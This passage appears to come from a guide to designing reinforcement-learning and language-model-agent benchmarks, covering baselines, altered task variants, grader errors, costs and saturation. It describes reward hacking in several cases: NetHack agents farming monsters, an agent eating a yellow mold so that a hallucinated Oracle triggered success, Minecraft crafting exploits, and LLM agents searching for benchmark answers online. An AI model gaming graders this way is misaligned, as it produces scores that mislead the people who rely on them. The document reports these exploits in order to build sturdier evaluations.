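Without randomness, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. Sticky actions lowered the Brute's score by at least 62% in every game, while DQN's scores changed by at most 11%. A third algorithm, which learned from hand-designed screen features, scored 18% lower in Asterix and 19% lower in Space Invaders, so sticky actions may make some games slightly harder even for agents that don't use the shortcut.

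Other kinds of randomness work less well than sticky actions. Many Atari libraries begin each episode with up to 30 steps of doing nothing, a practice Castro traces to DQN's developers. This varies the starting state but leaves the rest of the game deterministic, so an agent can still exploit a bug that needs perfect timing. Random delays are harsher than sticky actions. In Q\*bert, where one wrong jump is fatal, an agent facing sticky actions can cancel a move before it becomes dangerous, but an agent facing a fixed delay has to wait for the old move to finish. Sticky actions also combine well with frame skip. The emulator draws a new random number at each of the four frames, so a new action has no effect on only 0.4% of decisions (0.25⁴).

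Randomness defeats memorised sequences but not every blind policy. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, made simulated robots walk by moving each joint in a fixed rhythm:

target angle = a × sin(θ + φ) + b

Here *a* is the size of the swing, *b* its centre, φ the joint's timing within the cycle, and θ a phase that advances with time. The phase advances at one speed while the joint swings forward and another while it pushes back, and all joints share these two speeds. A robot with three joints therefore needs at most 11 numbers. An optimizer chose them by trying many combinations and comparing their total returns.

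The researchers compared this controller with four algorithms on five standard MuJoCo tasks, with ten seeds and 1 million training steps. It did about as well as PPO, which used 800 times as many parameters, and better than DDPG, an older deep learning algorithm. SAC beat the controller on most tasks, but not on Swimmer. The policy itself received no feedback, but the robots did have some, because the component that turns a target angle into a motor force normally measures the joint's current position.

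Whether this is a flaw depends on what the tasks are for. They are a reasonable test of how well an algorithm finds a good rhythm, but success on them is weak evidence that it has learned to balance. The rhythmic controller performed worse when Raffin and colleagues pushed the robots in random directions on 5% of steps, so a designer who wants to test balance can add similar pushes.

The simulator also ranked the controllers in the wrong order. On a cat-sized four-legged robot, SAC's policy walked at 0.81 metres per second in simulation and 0.04 in reality, while the rhythmic controller walked at 0.55 in simulation and 0.36 in reality. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked only in the simulation, which left out the dynamics of the motors.

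To test a new task, the designer can record a trained agent's best episode and replay its actions with a new random seed. A more thorough test is to train the usual baseline again with every observation replaced by the step number. A network with only this input can learn any fixed sequence of actions, so if it scores as well as the normal baseline, the task does not require observations.

### Very simple learners

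The next check is to train a linear policy, which uses its observations but only in a simple way. It multiplies each observed number by a weight and adds up the results to get each action, so Hopper, with 11 observed numbers and three joints, needs 33 weights. Random search can train the policy by making small random changes to the weights, running an episode with each version and moving the weights towards the changes that raised the return.

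Raffin and colleagues recount that in 2017, Rajeswaran and colleagues proposed linear and other simple policies for robot tasks and used them to show how brittle trained agents were. In 2018, Mania and colleagues introduced Augmented Random Search (ARS), which trains linear policies for the MuJoCo walking tasks. Researchers had been using these tasks to compare deep learning algorithms with thousands of parameters, so ARS raised the question of what the extra parameters were for.

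To match the published results of augmented random search (ARS), Raffin and colleagues had to remove the bonus that the standard reward gives a robot for each step it stays upright. Such a bonus can let a robot score well by standing still, and a simple search may never find a better behavior. A designer who runs random search only with the default reward could wrongly conclude that the task is too hard for random search.

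A task can still be useful when a linear policy scores well on it. SAC beat the rhythmic controller on most tasks, so a better algorithm still had something to learn. But the designer should publish the simple learner's score and could use it as a reference point. Raffin and colleagues rescaled their results so that random play scored 0 and the rhythmic controller scored 1. A deep algorithm that scores below 1 has therefore done worse than a controller with a dozen parameters. Control programs written by language models can serve as a stronger baseline of the same kind.

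These checks take very little computation. On HalfCheetah, a run of 1 million steps took two minutes on a CPU for the rhythmic controller and five for ARS, compared with 80 minutes for SAC. Ten seeds of ARS on five such tasks would take about four hours on a single machine without a GPU.

### Altered versions of the task

An agent can need its observations but rely on the wrong part of them. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good indicator of the ball's height. Researchers found that trained agents used the opponent's paddle to decide where to move. Maps of which pixels influenced the agent did not reveal this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that played properly.

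Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for shortcuts by changing Atari games after training. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites parts of the console's memory while a game runs, and provides more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. In a version of Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, the cars do not move. In a version of Space Invaders, the shields are one or three pixels further right.

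Most of the changes make the game easier, so that a drop in the agent's performance points to a shortcut. If the agent did badly on a harder version, the designer could not tell whether it had relied on a shortcut or met a harder problem.

The researchers measured the effect with a figure called performance change:

performance change = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_orig − R_orig)] / |S_orig − R_orig|

*S* is the agent's score and *R* is the score of random play, each measured in the original and modified games. Suppose an agent scores 20 in normal Pong and −5 in a modified version, and random play scores −20.7 in both. The agent's lead over random play falls from 40.7 points to 15.7, so the performance change is (15.7 − 40.7) / 40.7 = −0.61. A value of 0 means the modification made no difference, and −1 means the agent is no better than random play in the modified game.

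Blüml and colleagues tested 15 games with one variation each. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep learning agents, had a performance change below −0.5 in 10 of the 15, and the others did worse. For comparison, about 130 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. Their scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, whose variation had a new maze.

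The contrast is striking but somewhat exaggerated. The researchers deliberately picked variations that most agents played badly and that they expected people to handle, so "10 of 15" is not an estimate of how often agents fail on a typical change. People also had extra practice before they reached the altered game and could keep learning while they played, whereas the agents' policies were frozen. IMPALA's average over a larger set of variations was still above the human reference because it had started so far ahead.

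Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels handled colour changes well, but most still did badly when the gameplay changed, so reading the screen is only part of the problem.

Delfosse and colleagues repeated the experiment in JAXtari. They took PPO agents trained on the normal versions of their 15 games and tested them on altered versions without further training. Performance fell for most combinations of game and modification and rarely improved. Sticky actions were off, so some agents may have relied on exact timing as well as on misleading cues.

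Delfosse and colleagues also warn that not every modification is a fair test. One JAXtari version of Alien penalises the player for killing enemies. An agent trained on the normal game could not have learned this, so its low score is not evidence that it relied on a shortcut. They recommend reporting changes to the images, the dynamics and the reward separately, and keeping simplified versions apart from harder ones.

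When a test exposes a shortcut, the designer should usually change the training task. The Pong agent's reward encouraged it to rely on the opponent's paddle, which was a reliable cue in every game it had played. An opponent that sometimes moves at random would remove the cue. The designer should also keep some of the variations private, because Blüml and colleagues expect developers to start tuning for the public ones.

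### Rewards that drift away from the goal

An agent can earn a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. NetHack, the dungeon game on which MiniHack is based, is a well-documented example. To win, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. This happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for winning would learn nothing, so researchers usually train agents on the in-game score, which counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended.

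*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, describes a 2021 competition in which many high-scoring agents stayed on the first few levels. They killed monsters there over and over because this earned points with less risk than going deeper.

One way to check for shortcuts is to report a measure of progress that agents are not trained on. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls et al., 2026) reports both the score and a progression figure based on the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level reached. It compares language-model agents that chose individual moves with agents that could call ready-made skills such as "explore". Averaged over 14 models, skills raised the score from 84 to 318 and progression from 0.69% to 1.98%. Both measures rose, but these agents were not trained on the score and barely got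 beyond the opening levels. The measures could still diverge after an algorithm has spent a billion steps raising one of them. The progression figure is also vulnerable to a shortcut, because agents can raise their experience level by killing monsters on the first few levels.

A success check can also record a success when the agent hasn't completed the task. The NetHack benchmark includes a task of finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with an extra reward based on a language model's judgement of what looked like progress, and it succeeded in 40% of attempts, far more than earlier methods. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers then watched the agent and saw that it stayed on the first level, killed a monster called a yellow mold and ate it. This made its character hallucinate, so every nearby monster changed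 its appearance at each step. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the environment recorded a success because an Oracle symbol was next to the agent.

The success check for the Oracle task in the NetHack Learning Environment used what the screen displayed, not the Oracle's actual location. OpenAI's Minecraft agents exploited a similar flaw. An agent could make an item appear without crafting it by clicking on a recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment, and the reward function counted the item as obtained. Designers can avoid both problems by checking the event itself in the program's internal state. Similar loopholes matter for language-model agents, whose graders are often programs or other models.

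Some loopholes can be found by calculating how much reward an agent could collect by repeating a behavior. In a cooperative StarCraft benchmark, agents earned points for damaging enemy units, including units whose shields grow back, so they learned to wait for the shields to recover and attack again. If an agent can collect *r* points every *k* steps, it can collect *H* × *r* / *k* points over *H* steps. A target that is worth 1 point and reappears every 20 steps yields 50 points in 1,000 steps, so an agent will prefer it to a finish line worth 30. Subtracting the same number of points when a shield recovers would cancel the gain from each cycle.

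Designers can't find every shortcut by arithmetic. In the same StarCraft benchmark, agents learned to walk out of the area where they had control, which handed their units to the game's capable built-in AI. Returns rose, and the researchers thought training was going well until they looked at the behaviour. Designers should therefore watch the highest-scoring episodes of every baseline. They should do so again when a stronger algorithm comes along, because it may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed, as happened with the yellow mold in the Oracle task.

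### Tasks with a known best answer

All of these tests depend on the designer being able to recognise a suspicious score. This is difficult on most tasks because nobody knows the best possible return. A few environments avoid the problem because they are designed so that the best possible return is known in advance.

Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, generate a random neural network and declare it the optimal policy. The state and the action are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. At each step, the environment works out the optimal action and rewards the agent for being close to it:

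similarity = 1 − average difference between the agent's action and the optimal one

reward = max(0, 4 × (similarity − 0.75))

A policy that always answers 0.5 earns about 12 of a possible 100 points with the default four numbers per action, although Pleiss and colleagues say that a constant action earns nothing. The optimal actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so this policy is wrong by 0.25 on average and has an average similarity of 0.75, which the reward formula subtracts. But its similarity is above 0.75 on about half of the steps, and the reward is positive on those steps and never negative on the others. The average reward is therefore about 0.12 per step. Even an environment with known optimal actions should be tested with a policy that ignores its observations.

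The designer can vary one property at a time, such as the size of the action or the delay before a reward, and measure the exact loss. In tests with ten seeds, PPO handled delayed rewards best and SAC handled large states and actions best. TD3, a relative of DDPG, did very well on simple tasks but declined fastest as they grew. The environments can also test agents on states outside the training range. Average performance fell by 1.4% just outside that range and by 5.1% at the far edge. These drops are more serious than they look because performance is measured as similarity, and even a constant action scores well on that measure. An agent that falls from 0.95 to 0.90 loses a quarter of its lead over a constant action.

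These tasks don't require planning, because the agent can earn the full reward from any state by choosing the right action there. It never has to give up reward now to gain more later. Converse optimality, which Ibrahim and colleagues used, works backwards from a chosen policy and doesn't have this limitation. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to more kinds of task and attaches a proof of optimality that anyone can check.

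The proof works with costs, so lower is better. Each state *s* has a value *V(s)*, the lowest total cost from there on. For every action *a*, the checker computes:

residual = cost of *a* + γ × expected value of the next state − V(s)

A policy is optimal if, in every state, the residual is zero for the action it chooses and never negative for any other action. Ignoring discounting, suppose a state has a value of 10. The chosen action has a cost of 2 and leads to a state with a value of 8, so its residual is 2 + 8 − 10 = 0. Another action has a cost of only 1 but leads to a state with a value of 10, so its residual is 1 + 10 − 10 = 1, which makes it worse. Where algebra can't show whether these conditions hold in every state, the software checks a sample of states.

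The agent never sees the optimal solution, but the evaluation can use it to compute an optimality gap, the percentage by which the agent's cost exceeds the lowest possible cost. Ouerdane and colleagues used this gap to compare five algorithms. On a simulated arm that started in random positions, TD3 came closest to the optimum. When the arm always started in the same position, PPO was closest by a large margin and TD3 did badly. On a vehicle that responds late to its controls, PPO was near the optimum and the other four were far from it. A benchmark without a known optimum would have shown the changes in rank, but not how close the best algorithm was to the optimum.

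Another experiment used 160 generated control problems to compare two versions of PPO that differed only in their optimizer, Adam or RAdam. The variance across problems in cost relative to the optimum was 2.6 times as high with one optimizer as with the other. Raw returns could not have shown this because the problems had different scales. However, the statistical test assumes that the results are normally distributed, and a few very bad runs could produce a similar ratio.

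When the optimal policy is known, the designer can also use it to test the scoring code. That policy should have an optimality gap of zero, and if it doesn't, the evaluation has a bug. An agent that reliably beats the optimum has found a bug or a loophole. On an ordinary task, the designer can run the program they wrote to prove that the task has a solution, and check its score against a calculation by hand. Neither check shows that the task is worth solving, and generated control problems resemble few real ones, so these problems are better for calibration than as the benchmark itself.

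### A checklist and its cost

| Before release | Warning sign | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replay a good episode's actions with new random numbers | The score barely falls | Seconds |
| Train a baseline that sees only the step number | It matches the normal baseline | One ordinary run per seed |
| Train a linear policy by random search | It matches the deep algorithms | Minutes on a CPU for simple robot tasks |
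| Score trained agents on easier versions of the task | A large negative performance change | 2 GPU-hours for JAXtari's 15 games |
| Record a measure of the goal that is not in the reward, and watch the best episodes | The reward rises and the measure doesn't | Almost no computing, a few hours of viewing |
| Score a policy whose return is known in advance | The result differs from the known return | Minutes |

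Designers should replay actions, run random search, measure the goal separately and check the scoring code before every release, even one that only changes a default setting, because these checks take few resources. The baseline without observations is also practical. At four GPU-hours per run, three seeds on each of 20 tasks take 240 GPU-hours, or 4.5% of the example budget.

Testing on altered versions needs little computing once the agents exist. Most of the work is writing the alterations and confirming that they make the task easier. Blüml and colleagues' study took roughly 90 hours of people's time for 15 games. A designer can reserve a study like that for the few variations where agents fail for unclear reasons, and have two or three colleagues play the rest.

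## Applying the same choices to language-model agents

Most of the agents discussed so far start with random weights and learn everything inside the environment, but a large language model can already read, write code and follow instructions before its first action. Developers now use reinforcement learning to make such models better at practical work, which changes what a benchmark designer has to build and spend money on.

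Barber and Denain described the new arrangement for the research organisation Epoch AI in early 2026, after interviewing 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build environments. An environment consists of the actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files and simulated applications those actions affect. A task combines a prompt, which sets an objective, with a grader, usually automatic, which scores the attempt. For example, in a copy of a spreadsheet program, one task might ask for a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the result with a reference solution. Hundreds of tasks can share that program, but a coding environment often contains a single bug to fix.

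Developers can use the same package to train a model, to measure it, or to collect successful attempts for a model to imitate. An employee of one environment company estimated that training accounts for 10 to 20 times as much demand as benchmarking. If a model trained on the tasks used to test it, its score is weak evidence of how it will handle new situations, so a designer should keep some applications out of training, as with Procgen-style generators. But Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a review in which 7 of 17 agent benchmarks had no held-out tasks.

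### Paying for the model instead of the simulator

NetHack can run thousands of steps per second, but a language model needs a separate call for every decision. Cupiał and colleagues found that an episode cost $4.35 on average across 14 models when the model chose every move. With ready-made skills, it cost $0.59, because ordinary code handled the routine moves and the model made about a fifth as many calls. A faster simulator would barely have reduced either cost. Like a very large frame skip, skills shorten the horizon but give up fine control, so scores with and without them belong in separate tables.

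Long tasks are also expensive because providers charge by the token, a word or part of a word, for what the model reads as well as what it writes. If an agent rereads its whole history before each action, its reading grows with roughly the square of the number of steps, so a 300-step attempt involves about 97 times as much reading as a 30-step one. Providers discount repeated text, by 90% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). A designer can also reduce the cost by limiting how much history the agent sees, but the task then partly tests how well the agent copes without memory.

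### What it costs to build the tasks

Barber and Denain put the price of a website copy at about $20,000. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, though software tasks occasionally reach $20,000. Buyers who want exclusive use pay four to five times as much. These figures are rough because they are recollections from a small group, some of whom sell environments.

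At those prices, 100 tasks on a copied website cost between $40,000 and $220,000, and 100 tasks on the Slack copy cost between $320,000 and $500,000. A designer can spread the cost of an expensive copy over more tasks, but tasks in one application require similar skills. Suppose the difference between two agents has a correlation of 0.2 between tasks in the same application. By the earlier formula for the effective number of tasks, 100 tasks in one application are equivalent to about 5 unrelated ones, while 20 tasks in each of five websites are equivalent to about 21. Five website copies also cost a third as much as one copy of Slack. The expensive copy makes sense mainly when the designer cares about that kind of product.

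### Graders that agents can fool and graders that are wrong

The interviewees consistently named robustness to reward hacking, or gaming the grader, as the most important sign of quality. For example, a model might look up the solution, or find the fix for a bug in a later version of the same repository. One founder said making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision.

Agents exploit published benchmarks too. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) searched the logs of 21,730 attempts and found agents looking for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. A simpler check is to score an agent that does nothing, the counterpart of a policy that ignores its observations. According to Hugging Face, such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

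Graders also reject correct work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures from five web and desktop benchmarks. Two language models judged every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The researchers concluded that 15.3% of the failures were wrong verdicts (95% interval 10.4 to 22.0%). The agent had succeeded in 10.7% of the 150 attempts, and the task was broken in 4.7%.

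The type of grader mattered. In WebArena, which partly matches the text of answers, 5 of 23 recorded failures were actually successes. In AssistantBench, which uses the live web, obstacles such as human-verification pages broke 5 of 23 tasks. The audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures in WorkArena, which checks records inside a business application. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their audit doesn't measure how often graders pass bad work.

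XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) looked for both kinds of error before releasing *OSWorld 2.0*, their benchmark of desktop work. A coding agent wrote tests for each grader, two people completed each task, and several strong agents attempted it. In one example of a loophole, a task requires the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the waypoints, so a driving route would pass. Wherever possible, the graders check the final state of files and applications. Language-model judges contribute only 11.5% of the total score.

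### The pass-rate window

For training, a task also has to be neither too hard nor too easy for the current model. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested retiring a task once the pass rate reaches around 70%.

The lower limit follows from how the training works. Algorithms such as GRPO have the model attempt the same task many times and compare the attempts. In the simplest form, each attempt's influence on the model is its reward minus the group's average:

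signal = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose 2 of 64 attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Subtracting the average reward of 0.031 gives each success a signal of +0.969 and each failure a signal of −0.031, so training makes the successful behaviour more likely. If all 64 attempts fail or all 64 succeed, every reward equals the average and every signal is 0, so the model learns nothing from the attempts the laboratory has paid for.

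If the true pass rate is *p*, all 64 attempts fail with probability (1 − p)⁶⁴ and all succeed with probability p⁶⁴. The average squared signal in a large group is p × (1 − p).

| True pass rate | Expected successes in 64 | Groups that teach nothing | p × (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 53% | 0.01 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 14% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 6.4 | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 19 | almost none | 0.21 |
| 70% | 45 | almost none | 0.21 |
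| 97% | 62 | 14% | 0.03 |

A floor of 2 to 3% is therefore sensible for groups of 64. Tasks below it have the same problem as a sparse reward that random play seldom finds. The arithmetic supports the upper limit less clearly, because a task at 70% gives as strong a signal as one at 30%. The reason to retire the 70% task is that the model already succeeds at it most of the time, and the compute could go to something the model can't yet do.

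A task may be solvable even if a model fails every attempt in a pilot. After 64 failures and no successes, the true pass rate could be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence. One founder's solution is to have a second person solve the task without seeing the answer. Another interviewee suggested including some tasks with a 0% pass rate in the pilot alongside easier ones, since the model may become able to learn them after some training.

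Benchmarks need a different difficulty window. Ndzomga's band of 30 to 70% refers to the share of agents that pass a task, and it suits ranking current agents. A benchmark meant to last also needs tasks that people have solved but every current agent fails.

### Mathematics problems and workplace tasks

Mathematics problems are the easiest tasks to make. Many need no environment, because the model only writes an answer that a program can check. They are plentiful and easy to grade correctly, but they cover a narrow range of abilities, and one founder told Barber and Denain that they don't transfer well to other skills. Programming tasks cover a wider range, and unit tests can check them automatically, although the tests don't measure how well a solution is designed.

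Workplace tasks, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records, are closer to what companies want to automate, but their realism depends on how well the software is copied. A researcher at one laboratory complained that many website copies are hastily generated, full of bugs and useless. The designer can test a copy by running several agents on both the copy and the real program and checking whether the ranking is the same, as Li and colleagues did with their robot simulator.

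Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that laboratories should pay far more for each task. They work at Mechanize, which sells environments, so this is a vendor's case for its own product. They assume that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, and that tokens cost $15 per million, the price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time:

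500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If the laboratory uses the task in five training runs, the compute costs $2,400 in total. They conclude that it makes little sense to save money on a task that will use that much compute.

The multiplication is correct, but the result depends heavily on its inputs. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast by Erdil and colleagues, who put typical attempts in August 2025 at 100,000 tokens and expected the length to grow fivefold in a year. They also treat the selling price of tokens as the cost of compute, which overstates the cost if the laboratory has spare capacity it couldn't sell. Prices can also rise, and GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens.

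| Assumption changed | One training run | Five training runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $480 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt | $96 | $480 |
| 20,000 tokens, their figure for a software benchmark from 2024 | $19 | $96 |
| Compute costs half the selling price | $240 | $1,200 |
| $50 per million tokens | $1,600 | $8,000 |

By the same reasoning, a laboratory should spend little on short tasks, which include most mathematics problems. The argument also assumes that a model learns more from an expensive task than from a cheap one, but Erdil and colleagues offer no measurements of this, and a cheap task with a sound grader is not wasteful.

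Erdil and colleagues' arithmetic is more convincing as a reason to check tasks. If one task in 20 is impossible and a laboratory would spend $2,400 training on each, finding the impossible ones first saves an average of $120 per task. If training uses only $96 of compute per task, the saving is less than $5. Erdil and colleagues also predicted that prices would reach a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. About halfway through that period, Barber and Denain reported a range of $200 to $2,000, which was below the predicted level.

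### Text games

*BALROG*, a suite of six games for language models, favours accessibility and varied reasoning over realism. It includes simple navigation in BabyAI, text adventures in TextWorld and puzzles in Baba Is AI, along with Crafter, MiniHack and NetHack. The games need little computing power, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the suite as a student exercise. However, at Cupiał and colleagues' average cost, 25 episodes of NetHack would require about $109 of model calls.

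According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, each model plays every task 5 to 25 times and receives a score from 0 to 100. BabyAI, MiniHack and Baba Is AI count only complete success, while the other games give credit for progress. In NetHack, the score estimates how often human players who got equally far went on to win. Because the games vary in difficulty, the suite could separate models from the start. The Decoder reported that when the suite appeared in 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, averaged 32%, with 78% on BabyAI and 33% on Crafter. *BALROG* (2024) also found that models did worse when they received images as well as text, so the benchmark scores the two formats separately.

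NetHack is still far from solved. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PRO-LONG* that GPT-6 Astra had the best published episode on the official leaderboard, with a score of 20.6%. The official agent sees only the last 16 observations and has no tools. They gave GPT-5.6 a coding tool and a searchable log of everything that had happened, and its best first episode reached 25.7%. When the log carried over across five games in the same dungeon, the best run reached 40.8%.

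These are all best results, which rise with the number of attempts, so they are a poor basis for ranking models. The averages are more informative. Over ten sets of five games, the best game in each set averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. The surrounding software, or harness, can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. A benchmark of models should fix the harness, while one of complete agents should let entrants choose and report their own.

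Hints are another way to adjust difficulty. In *TextQuests* (2025), a benchmark of text adventures, xAI's Grok 4 got through 31% of the games without hints and 61% with them. Reporting both scores helps to separate an agent's ability to find the solution from its ability to carry it out.

### Desktop work and lightweight libraries

The original OSWorld has 361 tasks on a Linux desktop, and a typical one takes a person about two minutes. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which covers the officially verified version, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent at 90.2% in August.

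OSWorld 2.0 trades some accessibility and a larger task set for realism. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person 1.6 hours. Its 31 websites run on the benchmark's own servers, which avoids the drift that broke AssistantBench tasks. New emails can arrive while the agent is working, and some tasks require it to ask a simulated user for missing information. Each task has about 27 checkpoints for partial credit. At release in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the partial credit but completed only 20.6% of tasks.

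Steel.dev's tracker for *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) puts one run with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus at about $412. Later entries show Claude Opus 5 completing 31.4% of tasks and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 completing 32.0%. With about 100 tasks, that gap is smaller than one task, and the standard error at a pass rate near 30% is over 4 points, so the completion rate can't rank these two agents. Partial credit gives a finer comparison, but a half-finished expense claim may be worth nothing to an employer, so a designer should report both completion rate and partial credit.

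Prime Intellect makes the opposite choice for its public collection of environments. Barber and Denain note that it builds them on a small library called verifiers instead of Docker containers, which package a program with the system software it needs. The collection includes versions of well-known benchmarks, questions from textbooks and small AI research tasks. The library is enough for tasks that use text and a few tools, but a task on a full desktop still needs a virtual machine.

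### What one full evaluation costs

Kapoor and Stroebl's 21,730 attempts with 9 models on 9 benchmarks cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Ndzomga estimates that testing one agent on most of those benchmarks costs a median of about $800. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected the costs of three models from a public leaderboard in June 2026. The table adds Hugging Face's estimates for research tasks and The Decoder's figures for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

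| Benchmark | One run | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Airline | 50 customer-service tasks | $22 median, $180 maximum | Ndzomga |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 software bugs | $715 to $935 | Shi and colleagues |
| GAIA | 165 questions for a general assistant | $122 to $1,305 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 software bugs with images | $641 to $2,270 | Shi and colleagues |
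| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | about $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| Intelligence Index | Several benchmarks | $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8, $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 | The Decoder |

At Hugging Face's price of $2.50 per hour for an H100, the example budget of 5,376 GPU-hours would cost $13,440, enough for one run of PaperBench or 14 to 18 runs of SWE-bench Verified.

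A single run is rarely enough to compare similar agents. If two agents each pass about half of the tasks, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 4,400 attempts per agent, according to the earlier formula for the number of seeds. That means nine runs of SWE-bench Verified per agent, or $12,870 for both at the lowest price, nearly the whole budget. Comparing the agents task by task usually reduces the number of attempts needed.

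Repeated runs also show whether an agent is reliable. Hugging Face cites an agent whose τ-bench success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the agent would have passed all eight attempts on only 1.7% of tasks, so it must have succeeded consistently on some tasks and rarely on others.

Besides cutting the number of tasks, a designer can stop attempts early. Shi and colleagues trained two small classifiers on recordings of other agents, one to predict success and one to predict failure, and ended an attempt as soon as either made a confident prediction. On SWE-bench Verified, this reduced input tokens by 33% and output tokens by 29%. Scores changed by 1.1 points on average, and the ranking of 16 agents barely changed. That error is acceptable when choosing between agents 10 points apart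 but too large when they are 2 points apart.

A limit on spending per task is a simpler way to save money, but it can change the result, as an Atari time limit can. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit changes both the measured ability of agents and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. But spending more doesn't always raise the score. On Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks, one agent scored 40% at a cost of $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171. A designer should set the limit in advance, run a few agents at a higher limit to see whether the ranking changes, and publish the cost next to every score.

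## Recognising a saturated benchmark and choosing what to do next

Researchers learn little from even a well-planned evaluation once the benchmark is saturated. Scores near 100% are the usual sign of saturation, but an imprecise one. Agents may average 95% while a few tasks remain that none of them can do, and 80% may be the highest possible score if a fifth of the tasks are broken. A designer can measure saturation more precisely by estimating how difficult each task is and how far the best agents' ability exceeds that difficulty.

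### Rating agents and tasks on one scale

*How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) combines 395,092 trials of 44 robot manipulation policies on 212 test cases from four simulated benchmarks. Most of the policies turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Three are language models that control the robot through fixed software and have had no robot training.

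The researchers gave each policy a level and each task a difficulty, both in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. The two numbers predict the policy's score on the task:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − level) / 400))

A policy whose level equals the task's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. If its level is 400 points above the difficulty, its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10⁻¹), or 91%.

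RoboDojo is the newest and hardest of the four benchmarks. In October 2026 the best policy on it, WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, had a level of 2,195, and the median task had a difficulty of 2,250. The policy's expected score on that task is therefore 1 / (1 + 10^(55/400)), or 42%. On a task at the 90th percentile of difficulty, 2,758, it is about 4%. These scores are slightly higher than success rates because three of the four benchmarks give partial credit for failed attempts.

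Policies that ran on several benchmarks link the benchmarks' difficulty scales. If the same policies do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must have harder tasks. Developers usually fine-tune a robot policy separately for each benchmark, so the model represents a policy's level on each benchmark as its general capability plus a positive or negative offset for that benchmark.

To test the scale, Yang and colleagues hid all of a policy's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its other results. The predicted average score was off by 6.8 points, compared with 11.9 for guessing what the other policies had scored. But the link between one-armed and two-armed robots was weak. Results on LIBERO, a one-armed benchmark, predicted results on the two-armed RoboTwin 2.0 less accurately than that guess did. The researchers' estimate that RoboDojo's median task is 1,200 times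 as difficult as LIBERO's depends on this link, so it is much less certain than a comparison of policies on RoboDojo alone.

### A criterion for saturation

Yang and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best policy's expected score is at least 50% on 90% of the tasks. SimplerEnv, in the table below, contains the SIMPLER scenes that Li and colleagues checked against real robots. The randomised version of RoboTwin 2.0 keeps the same 50 tasks but varies the scene.

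| Benchmark | Release | Median difficulty | Best level | Tasks with an expected score of 50% or more | Months to saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | June 2023 | 1,024 | 1,834 | 100% | At most 12 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | May 2024 | 1,471 for both robots | 1,749 | 100% | 7 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | May 2024 | 1,471 for both robots | 1,815 | 100% | 21 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, plain | June 2025 | 1,524 | 1,984 | 100% | 0 |
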